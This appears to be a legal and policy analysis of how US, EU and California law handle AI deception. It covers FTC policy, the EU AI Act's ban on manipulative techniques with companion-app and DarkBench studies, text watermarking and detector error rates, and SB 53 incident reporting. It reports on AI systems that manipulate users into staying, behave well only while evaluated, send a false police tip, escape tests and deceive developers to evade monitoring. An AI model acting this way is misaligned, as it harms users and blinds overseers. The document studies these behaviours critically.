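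This last step is the weakest part of the proposal. As Moriarty points out, a company could obey both laws by altering the answers and telling its users. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that complying with a consumer protection law isn't deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to override the states. Sayyed (2026) is more sympathetic in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. He thinks people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives they wouldn't expect, but finds that parts of the statement depart from the FTC's established analysis. Until a court rules, a developer could face a state that demands changes to a model and a federal agency that treats those changes as deceptive if the developer doesn't disclose them.

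### What companies may keep to themselves

Consumer law mostly governs what companies tell their customers. Section 5 also covers omissions, but only within limits. Moriarty cites *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. The FTC refused to treat a "pure omission" as deceptive because deception would then have had almost no limits as a concept. It relied instead on its separate power over unfair practices, which depends on injury to consumers. A developer that has advertised its model's safety while concealing known dangers is therefore an easier target than one that has made no promises.

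In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose deceptive behaviour by their models that hasn't already caused concrete harm. Narrower laws require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

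Congress has been considering a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. The White House has moved faster, though its legal basis for doing so is uncertain. In October 2026 its new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A few days later, three federal agencies published detailed practices, but these were voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out of a test. They found that binding rules came largely from the states, notably California's SB 53.

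A federal duty to report would help only once a company knew what its model had done. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline that started on discovery could have saved some days, but it could not have shortened the two months before Anthropic knew about the tip.

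## Europe's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive AI techniques, regardless of what the company has promised. US consumer law, by contrast, mostly judges what a company tells people about its AI. The EU ban doesn't prescribe a method for detecting these techniques. Regulators can often detect deception without a special method when it appears on a user's screen, but proving that it caused serious harm is much harder.

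### The conditions

The article applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that:

1. the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
2. the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
3. it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
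4. the result is significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of such harm.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as an extra condition and describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective.

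Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or psychological weakness, and people may be unable to resist it even if they notice it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information in a way that undermines free choice. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers its severity, scale and duration, and how vulnerable the victims are. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act.

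Those fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file. Member states had until August 2025 to name these authorities, six months after the ban began to apply.

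### Techniques that nobody designed

Because the ban includes the words "objective or effect", the regulator does not have to prove intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and the final text added those that have this effect without being meant to. Under the guidelines, which borrow a test from EU consumer law, an authority can ask whether a technique is likely to sway an average member of the group it targets, without proof that it has. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider its likely effect on a particular individual instead.

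The European Commission interprets "purposefully" objectively, so that the ban can cover manipulation no human intended, even though the word seems to bring back a requirement of intent. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated it more highly during training when it used them. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. In support, the guidelines cite the same simulated evolution that Park and colleagues described.

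A company's precautions still matter, even if its intentions don't. The Commission would not treat manipulation as purposeful if it was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate steps against likely harm. Hallucinations may also fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health. The Commission judges such precautions partly by the state of the art, so better technical methods would gradually raise what it expects of companies.

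### A companion app's reply to a goodbye

Suppose a woman tells her companion app that she is logging off, and it replies that it exists only for her and needs her to stay. She stays for another hour, and this happens most nights. The message is likely to make her feel guilty, and it is misleading because the app will run the same way after she leaves.

The Commission gives examples of two companion apps, only one of which the ban covers. That app uses emotional cues that make users dependent on it and encourage addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to significant harm, including suicidal behaviour. The other app has a human-like design that makes it more engaging but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The legality of the goodbye message may therefore depend on how it affects the people who receive it.

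A notice that the companion is an AI would reduce the risk of deception, but the app could still breach the ban. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so the woman's loneliness would not bring her under it. If she were a child, the regulator could use that ban without having to show that the app impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

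| What the regulator has to show | Useful evidence | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | Replies to many goodbyes from test accounts | The regulator or outside researchers |
| An objective of distorting behaviour | Instructions to the model, training targets and internal emails | Mainly the company |
| Or an effect on behaviour | A comparison between users who receive the message and users who receive a neutral goodbye | The company, or researchers with a replica of the app |
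| An impaired decision | Whether users understood the tactic and felt able to leave | Researchers, through experiments and interviews |
| Significant harm, or its likelihood | Changes in users' health, sleep or spending over several months | Doctors and researchers, with usage records from the company |

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary testing and social science, and none of this requires reading the model's internal activity. However, the company controls some of the most useful data.

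### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides evidence for the first row from tests of six popular companion apps. The researchers had a language model play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, pressure to answer and hints that the user would miss something.

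In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the wellbeing-focused Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. A regulator could repeat this test cheaply. The result for Flourish also makes it harder for other companies to argue that a companion app can't simply let users leave.

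The test didn't show whether the companies had instructed their models to hold on to users or the models had learned to do so in training. On Character.ai, where users create the characters, the company might also blame whoever wrote the character. That would not necessarily clear it of responsibility, because the Commission expects providers to guard against foreseeable harmful behaviour.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built an AI companion and randomly assigned 1,161 American adults to receive a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative ones from it. Participants chatted for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye when told to, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

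After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A plea that began "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept them for 42 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

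Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that the messages changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that they impaired anyone's decision. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote back, and in about three-quarters the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. But enjoyment did not explain the extra time, which counts against the defence that users stay because they are having fun.

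The experiments provide even less evidence of harm. An extra 82 seconds of chat is not a significant harm by itself, and the researchers did not follow participants afterwards or study adolescents. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a more relevant Stanford study, published in August 2026, which found that people who sought emotional support from Character.AI and had few offline contacts became lonelier over time. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of manipulative goodbyes, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the app more often. A trial that randomly gave some users neutral goodbyes for several months would be much more informative, and the companies are in the best position to run one.

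In a last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with a fictional app. The needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The "one more thing" message did neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. An authority that waits for complaints may therefore miss the tactic that keeps users longest. The tactic is also hard to call deceptive, because the companion may really say one more thing.

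### DarkBench

General chatbots can also behave manipulatively. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts meant to bring out six "dark patterns", or designs that steer users against their own intentions. The patterns included sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Three AI models judged the 9,240 answers and found the patterns in 48% of them.

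The category closest to the companion example is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The rate averaged 77% and ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Differences this large suggest that developers have some control over the behaviour.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet manipulation, because the researchers wrote the prompts to invite it. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products. The AI judges may also have been biased. Google's judge was more lenient than the others towards Google's models when they favoured Google products. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, isn't deception of the user. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour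 their developers' products, but we can't infer what a developer intended from a model's answers alone.

A regulator could use DarkBench to quickly choose which products to investigate. It involved no human users, so it cannot show that the answers changed anyone's behaviour or did any harm.

### What the ban leaves out

The harm threshold excludes a lot of worrying deception. Suppose a million people each spend an extra 82 seconds a day with an AI companion because of how it replies to their goodbyes. Together they lose more than 22,000 hours a day, but each person loses only about eight hours a year. The European Commission counts scale and cumulative effects when it assesses harm, but it also says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, so a million small losses may not meet the threshold.

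Some deception has no identifiable victim. A chatbot might slightly favour its developer's products in millions of answers, leaving buyers a little worse informed and competitors with fewer customers. Under the guidelines, broader harm to society can add to the harm people suffer, but a regulator still has to identify a person or group that suffered, or was likely to suffer, significant harm.

The ban is also hard to apply to models that deceive their developers. The Commission's example of a system that behaves well only during evaluation suggests that the ban can apply, because testers are people and the system has misled them into releasing it, which they might not otherwise have done. But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. Deceiving testers in a laboratory is therefore not a breach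 by itself.

After release, a regulator would still have to find the behaviour, and a model that can recognise the developer's tests might recognise the regulator's too. Even if the regulator found it, fining a developer for being fooled would do little good unless the developer could have used a better test. For this kind of deception, the ban depends on technical methods that the Act can't supply.

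Better drafting could fix some of the other problems. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if the system is intended to create such images or, according to the text that Jarovsky quotes, if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the images changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm.

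Under a similar rule for companion apps, a regulator could check compliance mostly by saying goodbye repeatedly from test accounts. It would be hard to define a manipulative goodbye without also banning "Bye, I'll miss you!" The new rule still requires technical measures, since the provider has to install safeguards that work.

### Other laws that cover part of the gap

Defenders of a narrow ban can reply that other laws deal with less serious harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive treatment of consumers, without requiring significant harm. It applies most easily if the companion's plea leads to a purchase. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface design on online platforms, but not every companion app is an online platform. EU product safety law covers risks to consumers' mental as well as physical health, and the General Data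 Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to treat people fairly when processing their personal data.

The actions against companion apps that Mills described in August 2026 relied on laws other than Article 5. In January 2025, three organisations filed a complaint asking the FTC to act against Luka, the company behind Replika. They alleged deceptive marketing, fake testimonials, manipulative sales tactics and a design that exploited users' vulnerabilities. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million under the GDPR.

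The Italian fine shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on other laws. The authority cited poor age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data and a lack of transparency about how the company used that data. It could establish these failings without measuring whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone. But a company can fix its age checks and privacy notice without changing how its chatbot replies when users say goodbye.

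California legislators have considered regulating the behaviour more directly. SB 300, a bill that cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026, includes measures against manipulative engagement techniques and fostering emotional dependence. Such rules could protect users from many small harms that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover, but they would do little to help a developer whose own model is misleading it.

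## Europe's duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Providers can comply only if someone has invented a suitable technical method for marking the output and detecting the mark, whereas they need no such method to tell users that a chatbot is a machine.

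### The duty and its limits

The provider's method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. In practice, people must be able to understand the result of a check, detectors must work across different companies' systems, marks must survive editing and attacks, and errors must be rare. But the Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

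Because of this qualifier, a provider doesn't automatically break the law when someone removes a mark. The requirement also becomes stricter as methods improve, as a duty of reasonable care does. But a provider usually knows better than the regulator what is feasible, and may have a commercial reason to be pessimistic about it.

The Act's marking duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing, which the European Commission says includes correcting spelling and grammar. According to *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, short outputs such as captions, and communications purely between machines.

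Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system. They must disclose that a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic, is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that an invisible mark from the provider doesn't satisfy the duty to label deepfakes, because people have to be able to see the disclosure. The deepfake rule covers only content that people create as part of their job, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Someone who fakes a video of a neighbour for fun therefore has no duty to label it, although the company that provided the video generator should have marked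 the file.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had come into force. It gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The extension didn't apply to deepfake labels. The maximum fines are the same as for failing to disclose a chatbot, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, so a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €30 million.

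### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out which marks to use, which the Act does not specify. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in June. Signing is voluntary, but the duty to mark also applies to companies that don't sign. The Commission lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince each national authority that their own methods are adequate.

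For most files, the Code requires two marks. One is provenance metadata, a record of the file's origin that the program making the file attaches and signs with a private cryptographic key. The usual standard, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use, is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anyone with suitable software can check who signed the record and whether someone has changed it. The check is precise, but a screenshot of a picture does not keep the record.

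The other mark is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as slight changes to the pixels of an image. It is harder to separate from the content, so it can remain after the metadata is gone. Bontcheva and colleagues require providers to test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and being played through a speaker and recorded again. The last test would matter for cloned voices in phone scams, although the person answering would also need a detector that works during the call.

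Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer that someone copies into an email, can't carry metadata. The Code accepts a watermark alone for it, and exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Providers must offer free detection tools, but they may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts because its results are less reliable and could mislead people.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those three must still mark the output of any generative system they offer in the EU.

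Naming techniques in the Code rather than the Act is sensible, because experts can then replace a method without reopening the statute. A company may also use a different technique if it can show that the technique works at least as well. Until there are recognised benchmarks, however, companies will test their marks mainly against their own internal ones. The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, so an authority that wants to challenge a weak detector will have to decide what error rate is too high.

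### How a text watermark works

A program can slightly alter the millions of pixels in a picture without anyone noticing, but changing one word in a sentence may change its meaning. Text watermarks therefore use the many places where several words would work equally well.

Anthropic's Claude models watermark text with a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and it hardly matters which. Without a watermark, a random number determines the choice. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words instead, and the choice looks just as random to anyone without the key.

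Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

1. The language model gives each possible next word a probability, as it would without a watermark.
2. A program combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed.
3. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next word. "Overcast" might score 1 here and 0 in another sentence.
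4. The program draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off at random. The word with the higher score wins each pair, and chance decides ties.
5. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a fresh set of scores, until one word is left. That word goes into the text.

In a three-round tournament, the program starts with eight candidate words, which may include repeats. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which a program can calculate without listing every candidate. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. The check takes little computation because it doesn't require the language model.

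A single round shows where the pattern comes from. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the program draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the scores make no difference. The rest of the time it draws both words, and the chosen word scores 1 unless both score 0, a one-in-four chance. The chosen word therefore scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. If four in five words offered a choice like this and the rest offered none, the average score for the whole text would be 0.6.

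The watermark doesn't make Claude use "grey" more often overall, because the key favours each word about equally often across different sentences. To test the effect on quality, Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and unwatermarked answers to others. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses and found that the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably spoil ordinary answers.

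Marking may become harder as language models improve. When a model gives nearly all the probability to one next word, the marking program has few alternatives to choose from, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability more in this way. Google's method can leave a stronger mark if more candidate words compete in each match, but this lowers the quality of the text.

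### How often the detector would be wrong

To see how reliable such a detector could be, suppose it gives each word in a text a score of 0 or 1. People who write without the key can't favour words that score 1, so their texts average about 0.5, like the share of heads in coin tosses. Suppose watermarked text averages 0.6, and the detector flags any text that averages 0.6 or more.

A human text can score 0.6 by luck, just as 60% of a series of coin tosses can come up heads. The typical size of such a fluke, the standard deviation of the average, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of words. For 200 words this is about 0.035, so a score of 0.6 is 2.8 standard deviations above the human average. For 50 words it is twice as large, so the same score is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

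| Length of human text | Standard deviations from 0.5 to 0.6 | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms in a million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.4 | about 1 in 13 | about 79,000 |
| 200 words | 2.8 | about 1 in 430 | about 2,300 |
| 1,000 words | 6.3 | less than 1 in a billion | almost certainly none |

These figures are approximations based on the normal curve. Counting the possible scores exactly gives slightly more false alarms, about 1 in 10 for 50 words and 1 in 350 for 200 words. The Code's exemption for very short text makes sense with either calculation.

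Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 430 can lead to many wrong accusations when few of the texts are marked. Suppose an exam board checks a million 200-word answers, 10,000 of them written by Claude. About half of Claude's answers would score at least 0.6, so the detector would catch about 5,000. It would also flag about 2,300 answers that students wrote themselves, which is nearly a third of all the answers it flagged.

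If the board raised the threshold to 0.65, it would accuse only about a dozen innocent students but miss more than 90% of Claude's answers. Longer texts are a better remedy, because a detector can use a strict threshold on 1,000-word essays and still catch most of the marked ones.

Real detectors use more evidence than this simplified one, because each round of the tournament leaves its own trace in the text. They can also return no verdict when the score is inconclusive. But the main tests by Dathathri and colleagues set the false positive rate at 1%, and a school or employer would need a much stricter threshold before using the result against anyone.

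### What the mark can miss

Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of its watermark. In a factual passage, there may be only one right word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words that could carry the watermark. Computer code usually carries less of a watermark for the same reason, although comments in the code leave more room for choice.

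Proofreading also leaves little trace, because the watermark can only affect words that Claude chooses. If Claude changed 20 words in a 200-word text that a person wrote, the average score in the simplified example would rise from 0.5 to 0.51, which no detector could distinguish from chance. A translation leaves more of a trace because Claude chooses every word.

According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a complete rewrite will. The detector also can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. If the detector finds no mark, the text may have come from a person or from another company's model, which would use a different key or none.

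As of early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Files can also lose their metadata when someone converts or re-saves them.

The largest gap is content made outside the companies that comply. Anyone can run a freely available model on their own computer, where Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce. The alternative is forensic detection, which looks for telltale signs in unmarked content. Workado advertised a tool of this kind as 98% accurate. The Code makes forensic detection optional because the methods aren't yet good enough to meet the Act's standards.

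Paul Friedl objects to this in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026). Forensic tools may be the only defence against people who remove marks or use systems without them, and he thinks large AI companies are well placed to help build better tools. He also points to a dilemma over access to detectors, because making a detector more widely available makes it easier for attackers to work out how to avoid it. The Code nevertheless makes detectors for images, audio and video public by default.

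Friedl is right that marking is weakest against the people who do the most harm. But requiring all providers to supply forensic detectors today would produce more tools that wrongly flag people's own work as AI-generated. Dathathri and colleagues note that such tools may have higher false positive rates for some groups, including non-native speakers. A watermark detector doesn't have this particular bias, because its result doesn't depend on how polished or awkward a person's own writing is.

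### Honest users and dishonest ones

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many of its users objected. Some worried that readers would dismiss their work as machine-made even if they had used Claude only for help. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press officer who writes a press release and has Claude clean it up or translate it.

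Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, has doubts about labelling duties in general. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, Edwards (2026) writes that ordinary people will accept automatic marks while the unscrupulous evade them, and compares the duty to mandatory labels on spam, which have a hopeless history. Tools advertised as removing text watermarks had appeared by the end of August. She still doesn't think these tools make the law useless or put Anthropic in breach of it, because Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible. Most people won't bother with removal tools, so the marks will probably survive in everyday use.

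Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, is more hostile to the rule. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) argues that the EU designed it for a flood of deepfakes that hasn't become much of a problem, and that it will mainly help people who dislike all AI use accuse those who use it reasonably. He objects that a watermark treats many different uses of AI alike, because it shows only whether someone used AI at all. He has no sympathy, though, for people who object because they can no longer cheat.

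Masnick also points out that Anthropic marks more than the law requires. The exemption for standard editing would let it leave some text unmarked, but it watermarks everything Claude writes, worldwide. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region, which Masnick finds hard to believe. Edwards defends the broad approach. She reads the exemption as allowing Anthropic to omit the mark but not forbidding it to include one, and thinks it is reasonable not to separate writing from editing at this scale.

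Given the statistics, Masnick's worry is less serious for proofreading and more serious for translation. If a Hungarian researcher writes a paper in her own language and has Claude translate it into English, the ideas and argument are hers, but the translation carries as strong a mark as an essay Claude wrote itself. A journal that treated the mark as proof of machine authorship would be wrong about her, even though the detector had worked correctly.

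The limits on access protect her only partly. In early December, Anthropic's text detector was still in a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. That keeps it away from strangers who want to start an argument online, but educational organisations are also eligible, and they can punish someone based on a result.

This problem is mostly for institutions to solve. A university could require an interview and a look at earlier drafts before it accuses a student, and a journal could ask authors how they used AI. These steps would still be needed however much the watermark improved, because it can't record who had the ideas.

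### Origin and truth

A watermark shows only where a text came from. If Claude gives one user correct advice about a medicine and another user dangerous advice, both answers carry the same kind of mark, while a quotation that a person invents and types out carries none.

The Code describes the visible labels for deepfakes as information about artificial origin, not about how trustworthy the content is. Readers may not make that distinction, and Edwards worries that automated moderation systems won't either. A platform could start to treat a watermark as a sign that a post is fraudulent, or a missing watermark as a sign that something is wrong with it. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform was filtering content by watermark yet.

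Marking therefore helps mainly when the deception is about where something came from. A newspaper that receives a video of a politician taking a bribe can look for a mark before it publishes. Finding one is good evidence that the video is fake, but finding none proves little, because the video may have come from a system that adds no marks.

The marking duty does almost nothing about AI systems that deceive their own users. Someone who asks Claude a question already knows that Claude wrote the answer, and a watermark can't show whether the model was flattering them or hiding something. If a model misled its testers, its misleading statements would carry the same watermark as its other statements.

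### Deepfake bans and marking laws in the United States

A government could ban deceptive deepfakes instead of requiring companies to mark them. California tried this for elections in 2024 with AB 2839, which prohibited people from distributing certain materially deceptive images, audio and video about candidates. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

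A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it violated the First Amendment, which protects parody and a good deal of false speech. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The constitutional problem with AB 2839 was the state's power to decide which political speech was too deceptive to distribute. A better deepfake detector would not have kept the law from being struck down, because everyone in the case knew that the Harris video was synthetic, since Kohls had presented it as a parody.

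The law allowed parody only if it carried a label as large as the largest other text in the video. The judge noted that this label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. The EU's rule is more flexible. For satire and other evidently creative work, Article 50(4) requires only a disclosure that doesn't hamper its display or enjoyment.

California's AI Transparency Act avoids much of this difficulty because it regulates the tools and doesn't ban any content. Like Article 50, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must put hidden provenance information in the content, offer a free tool to detect it, and give users the option of a visible label. Edwards describes the Act as covering text, but the statute as enacted in 2024 lists only images, video and audio.

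Files often lose their metadata when people upload them to social media. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to keep it, but from 2027 California will require large platforms not to strip provenance information from the content they host, as far as this is technically feasible. Without such a duty, people who see a picture may have nothing to check even if the provider has complied fully.

### Whether companies would have marked text anyway

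Companies invented text watermarks and first used them in a large product before any law required them to. Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini when it published the method in October 2024, and it released the software for others to use (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

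In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but had not released them. Its staff disagreed about whether to do so, partly because some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it marked their text.

OpenAI could have lost customers to competitors that didn't mark their output, just as a company can lose sales when its chatbot discloses that it is a machine. Much of the benefit of marking would have gone to teachers, editors and readers who may never pay OpenAI anything.

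A common duty removes much of this disadvantage. OpenAI signed the Code in 2026, and Anthropic says it introduced its watermark to comply with the Act. The timing is good evidence that the law changed these companies' behavior. Public pressure or cheaper technology might eventually have had the same effect, but Google's software had been freely available for almost two years by then.

Google is the best counterexample, and Edwards finds it strange that its watermark met so little opposition when Anthropic's caused such a row. Users may not have noticed Google's. If so, a company could mark text voluntarily as long as few people knew about it, but such a mark gives readers little protection when they also have no detector they can use.

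The duty will keep competitors on equal terms only if authorities enforce it. A provider that ignores it could attract the customers who most want to hide their use of AI, and the companies that comply would then have a reason to make their own marks as weak as the law allows. Authorities with access to a provider's detector can check for missing or weak marks fairly easily, by generating a few hundred long texts with the provider's model and seeing how many the detector recognises.

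## California's duty to report models that deceive their developers

California's SB 53 requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report a few kinds of dangerous incident to the state, including some in which a model deceives its own developer. Consumer law and content marking barely address that kind of deception. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the incidents the same way. By July, California had a case that the law seemed intended to cover, but a state official said it didn't meet the reporting threshold.

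### Who has to report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A business that only runs agents on another company's model has no duty to report, even if the agents cause serious damage. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra obligations.

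The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The cases in the last column are invented.

| Event | What makes it reportable | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | A foreign state steals the weights and nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | A model's cyberattack does $200 million in damage |
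| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Runaway agents erase a company's records |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Behaviour that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk | A model hides a shortcut it took in a routine coding task |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale in the second row. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

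Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments limited some other categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What the state learns

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

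The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send more information later but doesn't have to. The developer could therefore leave out how long it took to notice the incident, whether it had seen warning signs, and what instructions the model was following.

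The public sees even less, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

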